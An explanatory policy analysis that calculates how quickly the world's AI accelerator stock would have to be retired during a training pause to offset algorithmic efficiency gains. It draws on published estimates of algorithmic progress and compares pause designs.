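# How fast AI chips would have to be retired to offset algorithmic progress during a pause

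## Why a pause might require fewer chips, not just no new ones

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, by running many operations at once. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most familiar kind. Companies link thousands of accelerators together in data centres. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) lists three uses for them: serving customers with existing models, research that leads to more capable models, and safety research. All three draw on the same chips, so chip time spent serving customers is not available for research.

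Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives typical figures from regulatory proposals: 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling for a training run. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach that ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours (own calculation).

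More compute generally makes a model more capable, and Gan cites an estimate that the compute in training runs has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Developers can also get more capability out of each operation, which is usually called algorithmic progress. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, defines it as a reduction in the training compute that a given level of capability requires, whether through better algorithms or better data. Its rate, g, is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. If g = 3, a capability that requires 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP this year will require 10²⁵ next year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* estimates that g is 3 for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Epoch AI considers this number very uncertain,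 and other estimates are far higher.

### Effective compute and overhang

Because of algorithmic progress, the number of chips is a poor guide to what they could produce. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen start date.

Suppose the world has 100 chips when a pause begins, nobody makes any more, and g = 3. A year later, those 100 chips can do a training run that would have needed 300 at the start. After two years they can do the work of 900, and after three years the work of 2,700. With g = 6, the three-year figure is 21,600 (own calculations). Each chip still performs as many operations per second as it did at the start, but training a model of a given capability takes fewer operations.

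The compute overhang is the amount by which the effective compute available when a pause ends exceeds what was available when it began. In the example, it is 200 chips' worth after one year. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from the research group AI Impacts, instead defines overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and the rules let them, and measures it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. At g = 3, a fixed stock of chips gains one order of magnitude of effective compute in a little over two years (own calculation).

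### What a pause stops, and what it leaves running

A pause is an enforced halt or cap on training more capable AI models, for a limited or open-ended time. Proposals differ in what else they would stop, and that determines whether the 100 chips come to do the work of 300.

The simplest version of a pause bars training runs above a size threshold and leaves research alone. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe such a scheme, a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt runs beyond a set number of FLOP. They accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold obsolete, and suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly. Lowering the threshold keeps legal training runs below the dangerous level, but it doesn't reduce the overhang, because the chips are still there and researchers still know the new methods.

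A cap on run size also does little to hold back the research itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many past innovations researchers could still have discovered under caps of various sizes, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios, describes a stricter variant. Companies would have to spend all their compute on serving customers, which would leave them no chips for testing research ideas. That should matter because *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the input that produces algorithmic progress. Even so, the AI Futures Project expects people to keep making models cheaper to run.

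A second design adds limits on research. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes one, drawing on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. States would prohibit training runs above a threshold, gather large clusters into monitored data centres, and restrict research that raises general AI capabilities or makes it easier to spread a training run over many small sites. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months. If the restrictions worked perfectly, g would fall to 1 and the 100 chips would remain worth 100. Barnett explains that they might not, because inspectors would have to keep track of researchers and interview them about their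 work, states may refuse to open classified programmes, and rules for human researchers become much less effective once AI systems can do the research. His regime would let chip production continue but track new chips into monitored data centres.

Other proposals limit the chips themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues include production caps among their measures. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, goes further. It floats a ban on additional compute and on building chip factories while capabilities advance slowly through software. Algorithmic progress is an intended part of such a plan. The installed stock (all usable AI accelerators, measured by their computing capacity) would stop growing, but its effective compute would keep rising.

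| Type of pause | Algorithms | Installed stock |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs only | Keep improving, at close to the old rate | Keeps growing |
| Cap plus limits on research | Improve slowly, to the extent that the limits hold | Keeps growing |
| Cap plus a halt to chip production | Keep improving, unless limits on research apply as well | Stops growing |

A production halt therefore removes the overhang from better hardware but leaves the overhang from better algorithms. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk*, an August 2023 essay, imagined a three-year pause in which hardware improved 64-fold for the same money and algorithms improved by another factor of 64, making an equally expensive run at the end effectively 4,096 times larger. These figures are rough guesses, but if they were right, freezing the stock of chips on the first day would still have left the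 64-fold gain from algorithms.

### Whether overhang is a real danger

People who worry about overhang fear that a company restarting after a long pause could immediately train a model several steps beyond anything anyone has studied. Society would then face, in a few months, changes that would otherwise have taken years, and safety researchers would have had less time with each intermediate model. On this view, a pause might even be worse than steady progress.

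If technologies normally caught up quickly after a pause, there should be historical examples. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) describes Jeffrey Heninger's search for them in several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technological progress. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the trend as people took advantage of inputs that had improved during the pause.

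Heninger found no clear case of overhang. The nearest was the land speed record, which made no significant progress from 1939, when the war diverted industry, until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, though it did not quite regain the old trend and soon stalled again. Fibre-optic cables fit the expected curve better, but their pause came from the difficulty of the engineering, so they are no guide to a pause that governments impose. Alcohol in the United States, banned from 1920 to 1933, is an obvious test, but Heninger could not find comparable cost data. He offers some reasons for the lack of clear cases. Governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and talented people leave a field that looks closed, and losing a large customer slows progress in the inputs it used to buy.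 He concludes that overhang is plausible and worth considering, but that nobody should treat it as the default.

The absence of precedents is evidence against a full and immediate catch-up, but it is less relevant to a frozen stock of chips. Heninger looked for industries whose inputs improved while their own progress stood still. Under a cap on training runs, AI researchers would keep improving the technology itself and would lack only permission to apply the improvements at scale. Losing investment would slow them, but it would not remove chips that companies have already installed.

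A commenter replying to the AI Impacts post suggests that the bottleneck in most technologies is research into the technology itself, so pausing that research builds up no overhang. For AI the bottleneck may be compute, which will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause. *Against argument from overhang risk* disputes that last claim, because a pause would cut demand for every input to AI, including chip design, chip production and new researchers. It adds that some of the work has to happen in sequence, so a company could not use up an overhang overnight. Critics in the same thread answered that Nvidia also sells chips for other purposes and that demand for running existing models would continue. One of them thought people disagreed because they had different kinds of pause in mind. This critic expected only hardware to improve much if governments stopped all AI research, and about 90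 percent of the overhang problem to remain if they stopped only the largest runs.

This fits *Cruxes for overhang*, in which Zach Stein-Perlman gives two conditions for a jump. The policy must end suddenly or fail to bind, and companies must be able to catch up to where they would have been. He suspects they would catch up partly, ending somewhere between a full return to the trend and a resumption at the old pace. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a company that had done one of 10²⁷ a year before. AI progress also brings in money, staff and tools for further progress, and a pause interrupts this. His other cruxes include how strong these feedback loops are and how much worse two years of progress would be if it arrived all at once. The first condition matters a lot for policy, because a cap that governments lift in small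 steps need not release the overhang all at once.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a company that pauses for 12 months while its compute keeps growing, and assumes that the pause teaches nothing about safety. Counterintuitively, the pause can still reduce risk, because the company then passes through the later, more dangerous levels of capability faster and spends less time exposed to each. In the illustrative scenario, an early pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points from 75 percent, while a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The benefit depends on the assumption that the danger of each advance rises no more than in proportion to its speed. If haste adds more danger than that, the result could reverse, a possibility Gan identifies with the worry about overhang.

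Forethought's essay puts far more weight on speed. It criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal that would hold back software while the world keeps building data centres. Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve their own successors, about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would then be 25 times faster than without the deal, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. These multipliers extrapolate from a single uncertain estimate. Even so, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), which judges a naive slowdown probably better than none, counts the extra compute left by an ineffective pause as a drawback.

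An overhang can also do harm before a pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two rival countries whose compute doubles every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheated at the start, but only 5.74 months if it cheated two years in. Its rival has less and less time to respond, and in Gan's example the two countries no longer have good reason to keep the agreement after month 18.9. These numbers come from an illustrative calibration and concern growth in physical compute. Better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips would presumably shorten the warning in a similar way, to the extent that they speed up a secret project as extra chips would.

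The case for reducing the installed stock holds even without a dramatic jump on the day a pause is lifted, as long as algorithms keep improving and somebody might use them, with or without permission. Governments could try to stop the research behind the improvement, but research is hard to inspect. Chips are easier to inspect because they are physical objects and most of the capacity sits in a fairly small number of large data centres. If the stock shrank as fast as algorithms improved, effective compute would stay level. In the example with g = 3, that means retiring 67 of the 100 chips in the first year and 22 of the remaining 33 in the second (own calculation).

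Forethought expects people to be very reluctant to destroy working data centres, even after a plan to keep building them has gone wrong. The practical questions are what yearly retirement rate would offset algorithmic progress, and whether governments, chip owners and ordinary hardware failure could together reach it.

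## Calculating the retirement rate that keeps effective compute flat

The example of 100 chips treated the world's AI hardware as one pool. Real chips are spread across many companies and buildings, so a planner has to choose whether to keep effective compute flat for the total installed stock, for the largest single owner, or for the largest group of chips that one training run can use. The total can shrink while the largest group stays the same size or grows.

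### Total stock, largest owner or largest cluster

Overhang is worrying mainly because somebody could use it for a very large training run, so the largest cluster looks like the natural quantity to hold flat. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre at the end of 2025, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capacity of about 470,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The site held about 3 percent of the world stock, which was 15 million H100e by the January 2026 count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The examples below start from that world stock.

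Operators could build a cluster larger than today's largest by linking several campuses. Epoch AI notes that this is uncommon but has worked below the largest scales. There is also plenty of compute left to link. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026 that held an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute, so the average site held about half a percent (own calculation).

If governments retired chips exactly as fast as g = 3 requires, the stock would fall from 15 million H100e to 5 million after one year, 1.67 million after two and 556,000 after three. If owners could choose which chips to give up, the largest cluster, New Carlisle, could keep all of its 470,000 H100e throughout. Algorithms would have improved 27-fold by then, so New Carlisle could do training that would have needed 12.7 million H100e at the start, even though the world's total effective compute had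 stayed flat (own calculations).

Holding the largest owner's stock flat has a similar weakness. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is 3.75 million H100e in the example. Governments could retire two-thirds of the world's chips without taking one from Google. They could also cut Google's share and miss the companies that train the largest models, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.74 million H100e, slightly above Google DeepMind's 1.58 million, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Renting also lets a company grow its cluster without buying chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e owned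 by its competitor xAI.

The total stock is the only one of these quantities that owners can't raise by pooling, merging or renting. It limits what any company or government could assemble, so it is the one to hold flat. Compute could still jump without algorithmic progress, since a single cluster containing all 15 million H100e would be 32 times the size of New Carlisle (own calculation). A flat total keeps the potential jump from growing, but only a separate limit on cluster size can address the jump that was already possible on the first day of the pause.

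The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has applied a version of this calculation to cluster size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban clusters of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. MIRI points out that if the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor. The limit of 16 would have to drop to about 5 after one year and about 1 after two and a half (own calculation). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses a rate of about 3 and concludes that the amount of compute under monitoring has to expand or start out large.

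MIRI also considered removing the chips. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much more time to step in. MIRI chose to leave the chips running so that people could keep using existing AI models, and to rely on inspection and enforcement. Retiring chips at a set yearly rate falls between these two options, because it keeps some chips in service while offsetting the gains from better algorithms.

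### The retirement rule

Let C be the installed stock in H100e and A the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the pause began, the same letter that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses. The idea of combining the two goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which put hardware and algorithmic trends into a single graph for the largest experiments. In these symbols,

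effective compute = C × A

A starts at 1 and grows g-fold each year. To keep the product constant, C has to fall by the factor by which A rises, so that a year later only C/g is left. The share of the stock that leaves service in that year, the retirement rate r, is therefore

r = 1 − 1/g

The formula gives a required share of two-thirds (67 percent) at g = 3 and five-sixths (83 percent) at g = 6. This share doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so it stays the same every year as the stock shrinks. A programme designed for g = 6 leaves half as many chips in service after one year as one designed for g = 3, and a quarter as many after two.

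Algorithms improve throughout the year, so a single cut every December would let effective compute nearly triple before each cut. Quarterly cuts of 24 percent would limit the rise between cuts to 32 percent, and monthly cuts of 8.7 percent would limit it to about 10 percent (own calculations at g = 3). As cuts become more frequent, the required decline in C approaches a continuous rate of ln g (the natural logarithm of g). For g = 3, that is 1.10, or 110 percent a year. The rate can exceed 100 percent because it applies at each moment to the remaining stock, which shrinks without reaching zero.

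The half-life of the stock, the time in which half of it must be retired, is ln 2 / ln g years, or 7.6 months at g = 3 and 4.6 months at g = 6. The rates below keep effective compute flat from a starting stock of 15 million H100e (own calculations).

| Algorithmic progress (g) | Yearly retirement rate (r) | Monthly rate | Half-life of the stock | H100e left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
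| 1.25 | 20% | 1.8% | 37 months | 4.9 million |
| 1.5 | 33% | 3.3% | 21 months | 2.0 million |
| 2 | 50% | 5.6% | 12 months | 470,000 |
| 3 | 67% | 8.7% | 7.6 months | 62,000 |
| 6 | 83% | 13.9% | 4.6 months | 1,900 |
| 16 | 94% | 20.6% | 3.0 months | 14 |
| 60 | 98% | 28.9% | 2.0 months | less than one |

The rows from 3 to 60 cover the range of published estimates that Barnett cites. The rows with lower values represent slower progress, which might result from limits on research or a shortage of chips for experiments. At g = 60, governments would have to remove half the world's AI capacity in two months and half of the remainder in the next two.

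The rule assumes that g stays fixed as the stock shrinks, although having fewer chips would probably slow research. It also applies the same multiplier A to any number of chips, although some methods help only at large scale. Forethought suggests that governments could deliberately favour such methods, because small secret projects couldn't use them. If much of the progress came from these methods, a much smaller stock would gain less from it than A implies, and r = 1 − 1/g would be higher than necessary.

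### Ten years of retirement from 15 million H100e

If chip retirements fully offset algorithmic progress for ten years, about 250 H100e would remain worldwide at g = 3, and less than one at g = 6 (own calculations).

| Years since the pause began | Algorithmic gain at g = 3 | Stock at g = 3 (H100e) | Stock at g = 6 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 million | 15 million |
| 1 | 3 | 5 million | 2.5 million |
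| 2 | 9 | 1.7 million | 420,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 560,000 | 69,000 |
| 5 | 243 | 62,000 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 250 | less than one |

Most of the retirements come early. At g = 3, owners retire 10 million H100e in the first year, 3.3 million in the second and 1.1 million in the third. They retire 1.3 million in the first month. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, would have a capacity of 1.1 million H100e in July 2026, and it estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million in total at the end of 2025.

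After five years the world's remaining stock would be smaller than Colossus 1 was in September 2024, when it had about 100,000 H100e. After ten years it would be enough for about sixteen clusters of the size that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored. It would reach a single H100e after about 15 years at g = 3, and after a little over nine at g = 6 (own calculations). MIRI wants a halt that can last for decades, so retiring chips couldn't offset algorithmic progress until the end of such a halt if algorithms kept improving at these rates. Long before then, ordinary computers that aren't counted as AI accelerators would matter more than the accelerators. MIRI expects that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and doubts that anyone could monitor them.

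Keeping effective compute flat doesn't make the starting level safe. Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1,979 teraFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, fifteen million H100e would perform roughly 9 × 10²⁹ operations in a year, close to a million times the 10²⁴ FLOP above which MIRI would prohibit training (own calculation). Nobody could run all the world's chips on one job at full speed for a year, but even a small fraction of them would exceed the limit. A developer with fewer chips could also reach the same total by training for longer. Retiring chips at this rate keeps the overhang from growing, but a cap on training runs is still needed to limit what developers do with the remaining chips.

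If governments retire no chips in the first year of a pause, effective compute will triple at g = 3. Retiring 67 percent of the stock each year from then on would hold it at three times the original level. To bring it back to the original level by the end of the second year, they would have to retire 89 percent of the stock in that year (own calculation).

### Why production has to stop first

So far the calculation has assumed that nobody makes new chips. If factories keep running, their output has to go as well. Let p be the factor by which new chips would enlarge the stock in a year if nothing were retired. The retirement rate, as a share of the enlarged stock, becomes

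r = 1 − 1/(g × p)

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI estimate, puts growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, 15 million H100e would become 49.5 million in a year. To keep effective compute flat at g = 3, only 5 million could remain, so owners would have to retire 44.5 million, or 90 percent. Across the growth interval, the retirement rate at g = 3 ranges from 88 to 92 percent. With 3.3-fold growth and g = 6, it is 95 percent (own calculations). More recent Epoch AI data point to slower growth. The capacity added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock also grew 2.5-fold a year, the retirement rate at g = 3 would still be 87 percent.

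Even 90 percent is too low after the first year, because it assumes that factory output shrinks along with the stock. Scrapping old chips doesn't reduce how many new ones factories can make. In the example, factories add 34.5 million H100e in the first year. If they added the same number in the second year, the stock would grow from 5 million to 39.5 million, and governments would have to retire 96 percent of it to get down to 1.67 million. In the third year the rate would be 98 percent (own calculations). According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than the 1.67 million the whole world could keep after two years.

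It would make little sense to build tens of millions of H100e a year and then scrap nearly all of them. Stopping production sets p to 1 and cuts the first year's retirement from 44.5 million H100e to 10 million.

Gan shows how growth in chips during a pause affects a developer. In his scenario, a company's compute quadruples each year, and at full speed the company uses half of it for research into more capable models. If the company starts a year late, it can follow the same research path at the same speed with an eighth of its compute, because an eighth of the larger stock equals half of the old one. The company in the scenario uses the spare chips for safety research, but a company that cared only about catching up could use them to go faster.

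*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that building more compute is good in a slowdown that rival countries coordinate, because governments can watch and defend data centres, whereas algorithms leak to secret projects. With plenty of compute, developers can also use methods that are safer but less efficient. Plan A deliberately raises capabilities through hardware, so it doesn't aim to keep effective compute flat. Its stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033. Even with no algorithmic progress, cancelling that growth would mean retiring 80 percent of the enlarged stock every year (own calculation).

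Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall, and accepts that more chips may be a safer route to higher capabilities than better algorithms. It argues for holding back on chips at first because restarting production later, though it takes time, is easier than removing chips already made. The high retirement rates above support this, and one more year of production at the recent pace would more than triple the stock that a later programme would have to cut.

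### Counting capacity instead of chips

The stock C is computing capacity, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures in H100 equivalents (H100e). It multiplies the number of chips of each type by that chip's peak 8-bit operations per second relative to an H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e.

A programme that counted chips could meet its target without retiring enough computing capacity. A company with 100 H100s and 100 TPUv7s, for example, has a total capacity of 330 H100e. Scrapping either type would retire half its chips, but scrapping the H100s would remove only 30 percent of its capacity, while scrapping the TPUv7s would remove 70 percent (own calculation). Owners allowed to choose would scrap their older chips, which are worth less and use more electricity for the same work.

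The stock has also grown so fast that old chips make up little of it. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the total even if chips lasted for ever. With steady growth of 3.3-fold a year, chips older than two years provide about 9 percent of capacity. Scrapping all those chips would offset roughly one month of algorithmic progress at g = 3. To retire 67 percent of capacity by starting with the oldest chips, owners would have to scrap everything they had bought more than about four months earlier. Starting with the newest, they would have to scrap everything from the last eleven months (own calculations). Either way, they would lose nearly new hardware. When Epoch AI released its count, the B300 already accounted for most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling, so a programme that spared the latest model would fail.

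H100e is an imperfect unit because it is based on paper specifications. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold. New chips are evidently better at this kind of work than their H100e rating suggests, so retiring the oldest chips would remove even less useful capacity than the 9 percent above. A regulator worried about AI agents doing research might want to give new chips extra weight.

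### When retirement falls short

A programme may retire chips more slowly than the rule requires. Effective compute then grows each year by a factor of

g × (1 − r)

At g = 3 and r = 20 percent, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.4 a year. It reaches ten times its starting level after 2.6 years, compared with 2.1 years without any retirements. Retiring a fifth of the world's AI capacity every year therefore delays the tenfold rise by about six months. The time to a tenfold rise is ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor (own calculations).

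| Yearly retirement rate (r) | Growth per year at g = 3 | Years to a tenfold rise | Growth per year at g = 6 | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0× | 2.1 | 6.0× | 1.3 |
| 10% | 2.7× | 2.3 | 5.4× | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.4× | 2.6 | 4.8× | 1.5 |
| 33% | 2.0× | 3.3 | 4.0× | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.5× | 5.7 | 3.0× | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.2× | 12.6 | 2.4× | 2.6 |
| 67% | 1.0× | never | 2.0× | 3.3 |
| 83% | 0.5× | never | 1.0× | never |

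The delay grows slowly at first as the retirement rate rises, then very quickly. At g = 3, going from 0 to 20 percent adds half a year, and going from 50 to 60 percent adds almost seven years. A modest programme therefore adds little delay for the number of chips it retires, while one that nearly matches algorithmic progress can hold off a tenfold overhang for a decade, even though effective compute keeps growing. The same retirement rate achieves far less at g = 6, where retiring half the stock every year still lets effective compute triple annually, as it would at g = 3 with no retirement.

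The first table can also be read in reverse. A programme that can retire at most a fraction r of capacity each year can fully offset algorithmic progress of up to g = 1/(1 − r). Retiring 20 percent of capacity in a year offsets 1.25-fold progress, 50 percent offsets a doubling, 75 percent a quadrupling and 90 percent a tenfold improvement.

Because r covers every chip that leaves service, natural losses reduce the share of remaining capacity that governments would have to remove, but by less than the natural loss rate. Suppose 10 percent of capacity fails or is scrapped each year without any policy. If a programme then removes 20 percent of the remainder, the combined rate is 28 percent. To reach 67 percent, the programme would have to remove 63 percent of the remainder (own calculations).

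Underestimating g has the same effect as retiring chips too slowly. If governments retire 67 percent a year because they believe g is 3, and it is really 6, effective compute doubles every year and reaches ten times its starting level after 3.3 years. If g is really 60, the tenfold increase takes about nine months. Overestimating g wastes hardware. If g is really 2, governments need to retire only 7.5 million H100e in the first year, and planning for 3 would make them scrap another 2.5 million (own calculations).

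## Which estimate of algorithmic progress to use

The retirement rule needs a value for g, and published estimates run from about 3x to about 60x a year. After one year, the 15 million H100e would have to shrink to 5 million if g = 3, or to 250,000 if g = 60 (own calculations). The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two different quantities, only one of which belongs in the rule.

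### How researchers measure g

Researchers infer g from past models, using each model's release date, estimated training compute and capability score.

Companies often keep their training compute secret, but outsiders can estimate it from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 8 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). It is also hard to follow a long trend on any single benchmark (a standard test for AI models), because the best models often answer nearly everything correctly within a year or two.

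With these data, researchers can pick a capability level, find the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date, and draw a line through the points. This takes few assumptions, but a line through three or four models can be implausibly steep. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Continued for a year, that rate would give a 244-million-fold improvement. Researchers can instead fit an equation that links capability, compute and time. This makes better use of the data, but it gives a wrong answer if the equation is wrong.

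### Where the 3x figure comes from

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models and used the roughly 231 for which they had enough information, released between 2012 and 2023. They scored each model by how well it predicted the next word in passages from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an old collection of English text. Researchers had reported results on these texts throughout the period, so early and late models could be compared.

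They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The researchers also assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more at a steady exponential rate. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add. If parameters and tokens each doubled in value every 17 months, effective compute would double every 8.5 months (own example). Their preferred version of the equation, out of about 90, gives a doubling time of 8.4 months. Their headline figure is that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This corresponds to g = 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 (own calculations).

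The estimate covers only pre-training, so it misses the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Its data end in 2023, before reasoning models existed. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that this assumption could badly distort the result, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, has since updated the data and now gives an interval of 1.5x to 64x, with the central value still at 3x.

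Planners, including MIRI, have nonetheless kept using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2x to 6x from the 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 3x for algorithms by 1.5x for better hardware and 2.5x for greater investment, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. It also mentions a newer estimate of 6x.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the 8-month halving time alongside a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a figure of about 3x a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The 3x figure doesn't corroborate the halving time, despite the similar rate, because it concerns the cost of running finished models, not of training them.

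### An estimate from the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gets 3.5x by a different method. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon grows because developers use more compute and better algorithms. If researchers know how much the extra compute alone would lengthen it, they can attribute the rest of the growth to algorithms.

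To find the effect of compute, Whitfill and his co-authors compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Developers had trained the models in each family by nearly the same recipe. A tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8 times (own calculation from their estimate of 0.454 for the exponent). In symbols,

horizon growth = (compute growth × g)^0.454

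A rough check gives nearly the same rate of algorithmic progress as the published 3.5x a year. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year, which requires effective compute to grow 13.7-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, which leaves 3.4x for algorithms (own calculation).

This estimate includes gains from post-training and is based on useful work rather than word prediction. Its confidence interval is wide, from about 2x to 37x, and it rests on only two families of models, in which the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off at the highest levels of compute.

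It is also sensitive to how fast the horizon grows, and that growth has sped up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a doubling time of four to seven months. At four months, the horizon grows eightfold a year, and the same formula with the same fourfold growth in compute gives g = 24 (own calculation). That is too rough to use as an estimate, but it means the agreement between 3x and 3.5x applies to an earlier period.

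### An estimate from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the short life of benchmarks by joining 38 of them into a single scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models. Because many models had taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical model could estimate how capable each AI model was and how difficult each test was. They then related capability to training compute:

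capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. As b rises, developers need less compute for the same capability.

The weakest part of this estimate is k. To estimate it, Ho, Denain and colleagues needed families of models that differed in size but not in training recipe, and their main analysis had only three, all from Meta, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But the Llama 2 family alone gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the full uncertainty range is 1x to 50x. They are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

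Other ways of analysing the same data give both lower and higher estimates. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7x, though this probably attributes to compute some gains that came from algorithms. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20x, but it can't easily separate their effects because compute rose over time.

The 6x figure is based on the models that set records for capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, meaning those that performed best for the compute they used. This gives a g of about 9, with estimates from 3 to 40. The two figures can differ because a model may set a record by using a huge amount of compute rather than an efficient training recipe.

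The 6x figure is the safer guide to a restart because it reflects what developers achieved with models near the largest scale. A company restarting after a pause would presumably use the best recipe available, which is a reason to use the 9x figure, but a recipe that works well for a small model may not work as well for a very large one.

### Catching up with models that already exist

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. It measures catch-up progress, which is how much less compute is needed each year to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much more the largest training runs achieve each year with the same amount of compute.

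Scher drew lines through the models that used the least training compute at each capability level, using models released from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from an index of ten benchmarks kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The median slope is 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted more is 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

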